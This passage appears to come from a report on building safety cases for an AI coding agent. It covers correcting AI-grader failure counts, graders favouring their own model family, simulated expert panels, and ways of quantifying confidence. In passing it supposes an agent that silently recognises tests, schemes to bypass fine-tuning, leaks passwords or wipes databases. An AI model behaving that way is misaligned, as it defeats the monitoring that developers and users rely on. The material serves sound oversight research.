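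Correcting the simulated rate with real sessions avoids the need to measure awareness. The correction covers the whole gap between simulated and real behaviour, whether it comes from silent recognition or from badly simulated tools. But a correction measured on overwritten files may be wrong for wiped databases, where the agent has more reason to suspect a test. If no wiped database appears in either the varied tests or the real sessions, neither method can supply a separate correction for that failure.

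## AI graders, AI estimates and AI-written arguments

Each of these corrections starts from a count of failures, and in a simulation of 300,000 sessions an AI grader produces that count, so its mistakes distort the failure rate. Developers also ask language models to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure, and to draft and criticise safety cases. Mistaken estimates give a decision-maker too much or too little confidence in a premise, and a badly drafted case can connect good evidence to the wrong claim.

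### Rare failures and false alarms

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions it does not flag. Suppose the coding agent sends a password to an outside server in 10 of every 100,000 sessions, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 100,000 sessions, the grader flags 9 of the 10 failures and 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless sessions, or about 100. The total is about 109 flags, roughly eleven times the true number of failures.

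If *r* is the true rate and *f* is the flagged rate, then

*f* = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00009/0.899, which is 10 per 100,000. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders.

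For rare failures, the correction requires an extremely accurate estimate of specificity. If the true specificity is 99.90%, a developer who believes it is 99.91% will get a corrected rate of 21 per 100,000, while one who believes it is 99.89% will get about −1 per 100,000, which is impossible. An error of 0.01 percentage points shifts the corrected rate by about as much as the true rate.

To measure specificity that precisely, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless transcripts, more than the whole simulation contains. Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of the human-labelled sample. By their variance formula, if people labelled 1,000 harmless transcripts, the 95% interval around an estimate of 10 per 100,000 would have a half-width of about 220 per 100,000.

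The developer can avoid this problem by having people read every flagged transcript. In 300,000 sessions, about 327 would be flagged, and one person could read them in 55 hours at ten minutes each. The readers would dismiss about 300 false alarms and confirm 27 failures, or 9 per 100,000 sessions. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity gives an estimate of 10 per 100,000, give or take about 4, which no longer depends on the grader's specificity.

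Sensitivity is harder to measure because only about 1 in 100,000 unflagged transcripts contains a missed failure. Someone who read 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random would have a 1% chance of finding a failure. The developer can instead plant known failures. If the grader catches 180 out of 200, its sensitivity to planted failures is 90%, give or take 4 points. Its sensitivity to real failures could still be lower if the planted ones are more obvious.

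Overall accuracy says little about either quantity here. A grader that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of these sessions.

### Reusing a calibration

Lee and colleagues show that correcting for a grader's error rates remains valid even if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, so a developer can add extra failures to the sample. But the correction assumes that the error rates depend only on whether a failure occurred, and not on which model is being graded. A developer who wants to measure the error rates once and apply them to every new version of the agent is relying on this assumption.

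Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this assumption can fail badly. Two graders marked answers from two models on MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam with known answers. Fiedler summarised each grader's quality as *J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A *J* of 1 means perfect grading, and 0 means the labels carry no information.

| Subject | Grader | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
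|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

*J* is also the denominator of the correction, so a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the calibration. In biology, using one model's calibration for both models could produce a confident result that the better model was worse.

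Gemma 4 may have performed weakly on Gemma 3's biology answers because they were harder to grade. A blind spot shared by the two related models would not by itself explain why Mistral Large, which comes from a different developer, has nearly the same gap.

Suppose the coding agent's next version writes longer scripts, which lowers the grader's specificity to 99.8%, while the true failure rate stays at 10 per 100,000. A developer who still used 99.9% in the correction would estimate a failure rate of 121 per 100,000 and wrongly conclude that the agent had become twelve times as dangerous.

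### How accurate graders are

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as graders. Each model chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared its choice with a trusted label. The three models averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of such judgements, but only 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-focused dataset. Guessing would give 50%, and five much smaller open models averaged 65% on the same safety pairs.

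A majority vote among the three models did not help on the safety pairs, where it was right 68% of the time. The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs. On RewardBench, all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. A hundred people had labelled each pair. On the main dataset, all nine models gave the same answer for 319 of 1,000 pairs, and that answer matched the human majority on 90.9% of those. If the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

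Finding one destructive command in a ten-minute session is a different task from choosing between two responses or classifying two sentences. A grader might do better at it, because a deleted database is more clear-cut than a preference, or worse, because the transcript is long. The developer therefore has to measure the grader's accuracy on transcripts like those in the safety case.

### Graders that favour their own family

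*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured whether graders favour models from their own family. The study used four families of open models from 2024, and no grader marked its own responses. Each grader compared responses to 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare the marks that a grader gives its own family with the marks it gives others. By that measure, Qwen appeared to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi appeared unbiased. But Qwen's responses were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so this comparison confuses quality with favouritism. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the marks that the same responses received from different graders:

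| Family that wrote the responses | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four AI graders favoured responses from their own model family, by 6.7 points on average. The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for response length and human judgements of quality. One likely reason is familiarity, though they do not claim it is the cause. Words in text from a grader's own family were about twice as predictable to the grader as words in text from other families, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

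AI graders also tend to favour their own answers, and hiding which model wrote an answer does little to prevent this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical grader in the main comparison ranked its own answers higher than outside graders did, and concealing which model wrote them removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in every model it tested as a grader of text about images, with signs that those based on Qwen favoured one another. But the effect is not universal. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

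Favouritism in close comparisons may not matter much when a grader is looking for a wiped database, but mistakes that the grader shares with the agent could matter far more. Suppose the agent runs a clean-up command with an option that used to only preview the changes, but deletes the files in the current version of the tool. If the agent and the grader learned from the same outdated manuals, the agent will run the command expecting only a preview, and the grader will label the session harmless.

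This problem also undermines the test with planted failures. Suppose the grader catches 90% of ordinary failures but none that come from an error it shares with the agent. If each kind makes up half of the real failures, the grader's true sensitivity is 45%. A developer who plants only ordinary failures will measure a sensitivity of 90% and, after correcting for it, report half the true failure rate.

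Using a grader from another developer should reduce favouritism towards models from the same family, but there is weaker evidence that it avoids shared mistakes. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different developers, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

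### A panel of simulated experts

Counting cannot settle some premises of a safety case, such as the claim that the company would withdraw the coding agent within a day of discovering a serious fault. Engineers often put such claims to a panel of experts using the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert gives a probability and the reasons for it, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

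In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and co-authors proposed replacing the human experts with language models. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. After each round, every copy received the group's answers and statistics. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final answer was a weighted average that gave more influence to copies whose estimates changed less from round to round.

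The panel estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in a published safety-case template would hold. The estimate was 67% for the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% for the defeater that models might scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Over ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

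The procedure is therefore reproducible, which Barrett and co-authors rightly count as an advantage over opinions that nobody can reconstruct. But reproducible estimates may not be calibrated. Calibration means that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. A panel could answer 67% every time when the right answer is 20%. The weighting does not solve this, because a copy can stick to a wrong answer, and a copy that improves its answer after feedback is given less weight.

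Barrett and co-authors tested calibration using 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although the humans sometimes had over six months' more information.

Good calibration alone does not show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered 35% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would give no information about which events were more likely. Success at forecasting public events is also weak evidence that a panel can assess a doubt specific to one company's safety case. Nobody has a collection of resolved cases in which AI developers had to decide whether to withdraw a dangerous model.

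In a more demanding test, Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity benchmarks on which many AI agents had known success rates, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. They ran the panel with several models. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Averaging the visible results instead gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panel's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates after grouping similar predictions, was 1.6 to 4.1 points.

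These are good results for ordinary success rates. An error of five percentage points makes little difference to a premise with a probability of 60%, but it is far too large for one that has to be 99% certain, and it makes an estimate of a failure rate near 1 in 100,000 meaningless. On one benchmark, the estimates were least accurate when the hidden agent was better than all the others, as is often the case with a new frontier model. The simulated experts also gave a plausible range with each estimate, but these ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

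Where no true value exists, researchers can compare the simulated panel with a human one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts and five experts simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 how much AI would help ransomware gangs. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. A risk model multiplies these quantities, so if two of them are half what they should be, the estimated risk is a quarter of what it should be.

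Some simulated answers were also inconsistent. They sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, although the instructions stated it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Human estimates are an uncertain standard too. In a study of malware development that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two panels of human experts gave estimates that differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of one of the human panels.

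Giving one model many roles adds little diversity. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that the same model's answers in different roles differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback, while different models' answers in the same role differed by 4.8 and 4.4. Asking fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini may therefore add little more than asking one expert fifty times. Disagreement between models is a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement between roles.

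### Safety cases written by a language model

An assurance case is a structured argument like a safety case, but its claim may concern security or another property. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared 46 human-written assurance cases with 217 generated by GPT-4o. It treated each case as a network of claims, strategies and pieces of evidence, with links showing which supports which.

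For two collections with both kinds of case, the researchers matched nodes in the GPT-4o versions to nodes in the human ones and checked whether the matched nodes had the same links. The F1 score in the table, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of GPT-4o's links that were right with the share of human links that it reproduced.

| Collection | Human cases | GPT-4o cases | Human nodes with a match | F1 score for links |
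|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 32 | 99% | 0.18 |
| Second | 5 | 185 | 75% | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o reproduces the content of an assurance case more reliably than its structure. In the coding agent's safety case, a structural mistake might place the result of the planted-failure test under the claim that simulated sessions resemble real ones. Both statements could be true, but the result would not be evidence for the claim. A reader who checks the statements one at a time could easily miss the mistake.

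The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The published matching rule sets no minimum similarity, so a generated case can score well just by having enough nodes. In the second collection, GPT-4o's cases averaged 17 nodes and the human ones 24, which could explain much of the lower match rate. GPT-4o also added the links after generating the cases, when the researchers asked it to connect the existing statements. A different set of links can still make a sound argument, and the study did not measure the quality of the arguments. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

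The researchers also trained programs to tell human-written cases from generated ones. The best programs classified about 70 of 72 test cases correctly, but guessing "generated" every time would have got 61 right, because only 11 were human-written. Most of the human-written cases concerned drones and used a different format from the generated ones, so the programs may have learned to recognise the format or subject instead of the author.

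Developers can also use a language model as a critic, as *CoDefeater* proposed in 2024. Barrett and co-authors recommend automatic searches for defeaters as an aid to the team that writes the case, after which people elsewhere in the company and outside reviewers would look for more. This order makes sense because a model that helped write an argument may overlook the same gaps when reviewing it.

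A model's failure to find further defeaters is weak evidence that none remain unless the developer knows how many it usually misses. To measure this, the developer could plant faults in finished cases, such as by removing a necessary side claim from one and attaching evidence to the wrong claim in another, and count how many the model finds. The developer should also record how many of the proposed defeaters survive human review, because a model that lists 200 defeaters, of which 5 are sound, may take up more of the reviewers' time than it saves.

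### The case for AI assistance and the checks it needs

AI assistance helps with large workloads. A grader can read all 300,000 transcripts, far more than people could. Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for nine risk models, and a single model required up to 50 from each human expert. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, suggests using simulated experts to supplement or possibly replace human ones, provided that the simulated experts follow a structured process.

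Speed also makes it possible to find and correct mistakes. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts estimated ransom payments well below the human panel's estimate. Their written reasons showed that most had multiplied the average payment by the chance that a victim pays, although the question concerned only victims who do pay. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran the simulated panel again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. But the problem came to light only because there was a human panel to compare against, and a developer with only the simulated estimates might never have looked for it.

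The consistency of AI graders is less certain. A developer can give a grader the same instructions for every transcript, which is difficult with a large team of people. But when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two responses, their graders chose a different winner 55% of the time. Developers should therefore check whether irrelevant changes, such as reordering the material, affect the grader's verdict.

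Human readers should label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the grader's verdict, which could influence them. Two people should read each transcript, because people also disagree with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same answer for only 266 of 400 comparisons. The labelled sample can reveal common errors but is too small to find the rare failures that the grader misses.

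Planting known failures, especially from several sources, can test whether an AI grader misses some kinds of failure. Failures by earlier versions of the agent are useful because they include mistakes that the agent's model family has made. People have to find these failures independently of the grader, since a set containing only failures the grader flagged would give it a perfect score.

A second grader from a different developer provides a further check. It is most useful if people read every transcript on which the two graders disagree. If either grader alone can raise an alarm, the pair will miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms. A majority vote could discard a correct alarm that only one grader raised.

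Finally, the developer needs a record of where each piece of AI-generated evidence came from (its provenance). For a label or an estimate, the record should include the exact model version, its instructions, the material it received, its full output and any changes people made. For an argument, it should show which claims and links a model wrote and who reviewed them. If the developer later finds that one version of the grader never opened long scripts, it can use the record to identify every failure rate that depends on that version and regrade the affected sessions.

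## What an unverifiable input does to confidence

Even a developer who records the source of every piece of evidence will rely on some inputs that nobody can check before release. The coding agent's developer may have good reason to think that the simulated server is still realistic in the ninth hour of a session, but have no real session of that length to compare it with. An unverifiable input is a premise, number or piece of evidence that the person relying on the case cannot check when making the decision. Such inputs limit how much confidence the conclusion deserves, and elementary probability gives a rough estimate of that limit.

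### Why an input may be impossible to check

The developer may keep the grader's instructions, the transcripts or the results of a validation test confidential. The developer can then check evidence that an outside reviewer can't, so the two can reasonably have different degrees of confidence in the same claim.

Other facts can be known only after deployment, such as how many customers will connect the agent to a payroll system or what tricks attackers will try on it. The developer can forecast these things and compare the forecasts with what happens.

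There are also facts that no available test can reveal. The agent might recognise that it is being tested, without saying so, in exactly those sessions where it could do serious harm, and current detectors could miss this. Nor can available tests confirm extremely low failure rates. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, mention a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion hours for some aircraft electronics. By the 3/*n* rule, testing that directly would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand systems running day and night.

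The remedy depends on why a fact can't be verified. Disclosure can settle a fact that was withheld, and monitoring can settle one about deployment, although customers bear the risk in the meantime. Neither helps when no existing test can reveal the fact, so the developer then has to find a new test or stop relying on that fact.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) study calculations that give catastrophes a very low probability, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. They point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. A decision-maker needs a probability that also allows for a flaw in the argument.

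Let *X* be the event that harm occurs and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Harm occurs either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Writing "|" for "given", this means

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

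Suppose a simulation puts the risk of a severe action by the coding agent at 1 in 1,000,000 sessions. There is a 5% chance that the simulator is invalid for this purpose, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

risk = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000. This is 51 times the simulated risk, and 98% of it comes from the possibility that the simulator is invalid.

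More simulation would barely reduce the total risk. Even if running a hundred times as many sessions lowered the simulated risk to 1 in 100 million, the total risk would fall only from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000. Halving the doubt about the simulator would lower it to 2.6 in 100,000. In this example, each percentage point of doubt adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is all the risk the developer's top-level claim allows.

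The expected number of severe actions in a million sessions is 51, but this is an average over two very different possibilities. There will be about one if the simulator is valid and about 1,000 if it isn't. A decision-maker should know this, because a 5% chance of 1,000 wiped databases may call for different precautions than a predictable loss of 51.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work is wrong. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures are only loosely relevant to simulators, but they make a 5% doubt about a new imitation of customers' servers seem reasonable.

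Ord and colleagues estimate the doubt more carefully by considering errors in the theory, the model and the calculations separately. A driving simulator could use an inadequate theory of friction, apply a good theory in a model that omits the delay before the brakes work, or contain a programming error. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million.

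A flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the system is dangerous. An influential analysis put the risk that an American collider would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though anyone alive to check would find that the Earth had survived, however great the danger had been. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion.

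One objection to the formula is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative estimate is higher. Their reply is convincing for a risk of 1 in a million, but it would not apply to the 4% of simulated sessions in which the agent overwrites a wanted file, because a faulty simulator might overstate that rate.

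A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a good estimate of the risk if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues suggest working backwards from the acceptable total. With a 5% doubt and a limit of 1 in 100,000, the coding agent's risk with an invalid simulator must be at most

(0.00001 − 0.00000095)/0.05 ≈ 0.00018,

or about 1 in 5,500. By the 3/*n* rule, about 16,600 clean real sessions would support this at the 95% level without relying on the simulator at all. That is a large trial, but much smaller than the 300,000 real sessions needed to support 1 in 100,000 directly. The saving depends on the 5% figure. With a doubt of 20%, the trial would need about 65,000 sessions.

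### Combining doubts

The 5% in this example covers only the simulator, but the step from simulated to real sessions needs all five premises described earlier. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%.

The developer may not know whether the five premises are independent. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5%, or 25%, however the premises depend on each other. The probability that all five are true is therefore at least 75%. It would be exactly 75% if no two premises could be false together, and 95% if the premises were always all true or all false.

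This is the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the agent is safe. If the risk when the argument fails is again 1 in 1,000, a 23% chance that it fails raises the total risk to about 23 in 100,000.

To have 95% confidence in all five premises, the developer would need about 99% confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a similar result for part of a safety case on cyberattacks, where 95% confidence overall required 99.3% in each of seven components. The paper describes this as very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete case has many more components.

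Confidence increases when two lines of evidence each support the whole claim. Suppose simulated sessions and an examination of an agent's internal activity both indicate that the agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

Now suppose there is an 8% chance of a shared error, for example because both methods use the same collection of artificial tasks. For each line to be wrong 10% of the time in total, it must be wrong by itself in about 2.2% of the remaining cases. The chance that both are wrong is then

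0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8%.

The second line of evidence reduces the doubt from 10% to 8% instead of 1%. A third line subject to the same error would leave it at 8%.

### Reasoning from the worst case

Bishop and colleagues assume the worst about the risk if an argument is unsound, rather than guessing it. They use Bayesian inference. An assessor describes beliefs about an unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it as test results arrive. Experts find it hard to specify a complete prior, but conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs they can justify. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support.

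Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the failure probability is at most *y*, with doubt *x*. The worst prior that fits this belief gives a probability of 1 − *x* to a failure rate of exactly *y*, and a probability of *x* to a system that always fails. The chance that the next use fails is then

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with harm treated as certain when the argument is unsound. If *x* is 5% and *y* is 1 in a million, the result is about 5%. The result can never be lower than the doubt, *x*. The developer would need 99.9991% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million to claim a risk of 1 in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too conservative to be useful before the system has been in operation.

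Successful operation quickly makes the bound less extreme, because even one success rules out a system that always fails. After *n* uses without a failure, the worst prior assigns the doubt *x* to some failure rate *z* between *y* and 1. This rate is high enough to matter but low enough to make *n* successes plausible. Updating on the successes with Bayes' rule changes the doubt from *x* to

*d* = *x*(1 − *z*)^*n* / [*x*(1 − *z*)^*n* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n*].

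The chance that the next use fails is then at most the maximum of *dz* + (1 − *d*)*y* over all *z* in that range.

In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails in at most 5 of 10,000 uses. The upper bound on the chance that the next use fails is about 105 in 10,000 before any operation, 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 uses without a failure, and 5.04 in 10,000 after 1,000. It never falls below 5 in 10,000, because the expert hasn't said how likely lower failure rates are.

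For the coding agent, with *x* at 5% and *y* at 1 in a million, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000 after about 2,100 sessions without a failure. These have to be real sessions, because the formula assumes that use is representative and that every failure is recorded.

The 2,100 sessions are enough for the bound on the chance that the next session fails, but they add little support for the developer's top-level claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The worst prior for that claim assigns the 5% doubt to a rate just above 1 in 100,000, and an agent with that rate would complete 2,100 clean sessions 98% of the time. The sessions therefore raise confidence in the claim only from 95% to 95.1%. If the developer mistakenly reused the worst prior for the next-session bound, they would calculate 98% instead.

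*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of automated vehicles, warns that no single prior is the worst case for every question, and that using the wrong one leads to unjustified optimism. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) adds that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs and the statistical model.

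Experts can support a smaller bound if they have reason to think the system might have no faults. If the expert in the earlier example gives this a 50% chance, the bound after 1,000 clean uses is 1.9 in 10,000 instead of 5.04. Such a belief would be hard to defend for a large language model, but it is more plausible for a simple safeguard, such as a container with no network connection.

### When the doubt is itself uncertain

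In practice, the developer won't know that the doubt about the simulator is exactly 5%. If the evidence justifies only a range from 1% to 20%, the worst-case risk before any real use is 20%, because *x* + *y* − *xy* increases with *x*.

If the risk with an invalid simulator is assumed to be a less extreme 1 in 1,000, the total risk is between about 1.1 and 20 in 100,000. If that risk could instead be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the total is between 0.2 and 200 in 100,000. The developer's limit of 1 in 100,000 falls within this range, so the calculation can't show whether the agent meets it.

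The developer could reduce the range to a single number by weighting the possibilities. If doubts of 1% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 10.5%, and the formula can use that to give the risk in the next session. But the equal weights are another unverifiable input, and so is any probability that someone assigns to them. A panel of simulated experts could supply weights in minutes, but the weights would be no easier to check. A cautious decision-maker can avoid this regress by using the top of the range, but someone still has to justify that upper limit, because without one the worst case is certain failure.

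The appropriate range depends on who is judging. A developer who has seen good validation results may be able to justify a maximum doubt of 5%, while a reviewer who hasn't seen them may have no reason to go below 30%. If the risk with an invalid simulator is 1 in 1,000, the developer calculates a total risk of at most 5 in 100,000, and the reviewer at most 30 in 100,000. Withholding good evidence therefore counts against the developer, unless the reviewer simply accepts the developer's figure.

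### The dispute over numbers

Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether to use the numerical degrees of belief that these calculations require. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that assessing risk properly requires a number for the confidence in each claim. Words can also mislead, as they did before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when officials gave the plan a "fair chance" of success and readers took the phrase to mean different things.

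Numbers can hide important doubts. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers worried about how rubber seals would perform in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives this example but still considers numbers useful if people attach them late enough in the process.

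Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) present Assurance 2.0 as a way to reach justified confidence. The assessor first checks that the claims and evidence logically support the conclusion, then looks for defeaters and either resolves each one or accepts it as a negligible risk. The assessor assigns probabilities to the evidence only after these steps, then combines them step by step up to the top-level claim.

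Bloomfield and Rushby used to combine confidence by multiplying probabilities or adding doubts, as in the example with five premises. They now recommend these methods only for certain kinds of argument, because the results are usually very low and ignore how the claims relate to each other. This table applies their rules to three supporting claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Rule | Resulting confidence |
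|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply, using confidence given that the earlier claims are true (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but their coverage overlaps completely | Take the highest | 90% |
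| Each supports the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 99.7% |

The choice of rule can matter more than moderate errors in the numbers. The coding agent's five premises belong in the first three rows, because the argument fails if any of them is false. Averaging them would give 95% and hide most of the doubt.

In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, adding evidence oddly lowers the calculated confidence in a claim. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, their combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby are only 90% confident of the independence, so they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than testing provided alone. If the independence fails, confidence should still be at least the 95% from testing.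 Including that case raises the combined figure to at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, are much more sceptical in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reviewed twelve techniques and observed that most proposals offered a single plausible example instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past projects. They then looked for cases in which the techniques gave implausible results, and found such cases for nine.

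Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples. In one, confidence is high in all but one of an argument's many supporting claims, and a technique that averages them still produces high confidence in the conclusion. In another, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. In a third, a system is safe only if its list of hazards is complete, but reducing confidence that the list is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

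Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with such a doubtful claim before anyone calculated a probability. They consider the splitting example contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. For the hazard list, they multiply by the confidence that it is complete, which lowers confidence in the system's safety from 89.9% to almost zero.

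These are reasonable replies to the extreme cases, but a moderately doubtful premise could still cause trouble. Suppose an argument has twenty necessary premises, nineteen with 99% confidence and one with 70%. An assessor might accept the weakest as probably true, and the average would then be 97.6%, although confidence that all twenty are true can't exceed 70%. Assurance 2.0 has suitable rules for this argument, but the assessor has to choose one of them. Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that the method gives reliable results in practice, and avoiding the known counterexamples doesn't provide it.

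Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, share the concern about implausible results and describe a qualitative alternative called eliminative induction. The assessor lists possible defeaters and tries to eliminate them one at a time, gaining confidence with each one eliminated. This avoids false precision and shows a reviewer which doubts remain. Unlike Ord and colleagues' formula, however, it doesn't show whether those doubts matter more than a lack of simulated sessions.

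Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, defend a more modest use of numbers. They accept that experts' estimates may be inaccurate and that software can turn several rough guesses into a spuriously exact result such as 73.3662625%. They therefore treat the estimates as starting points, vary them and compare the relative changes in confidence in the top-level claim.

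Safety cases usually have a tree structure, which does not show when separate branches depend on the same person or piece of equipment. Hobbs and colleagues added this information to a train control system's safety case, which had 42 pieces of evidence, and had a program look for suspicious patterns. The program found that one engineer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top-level claim by about two-thirds.

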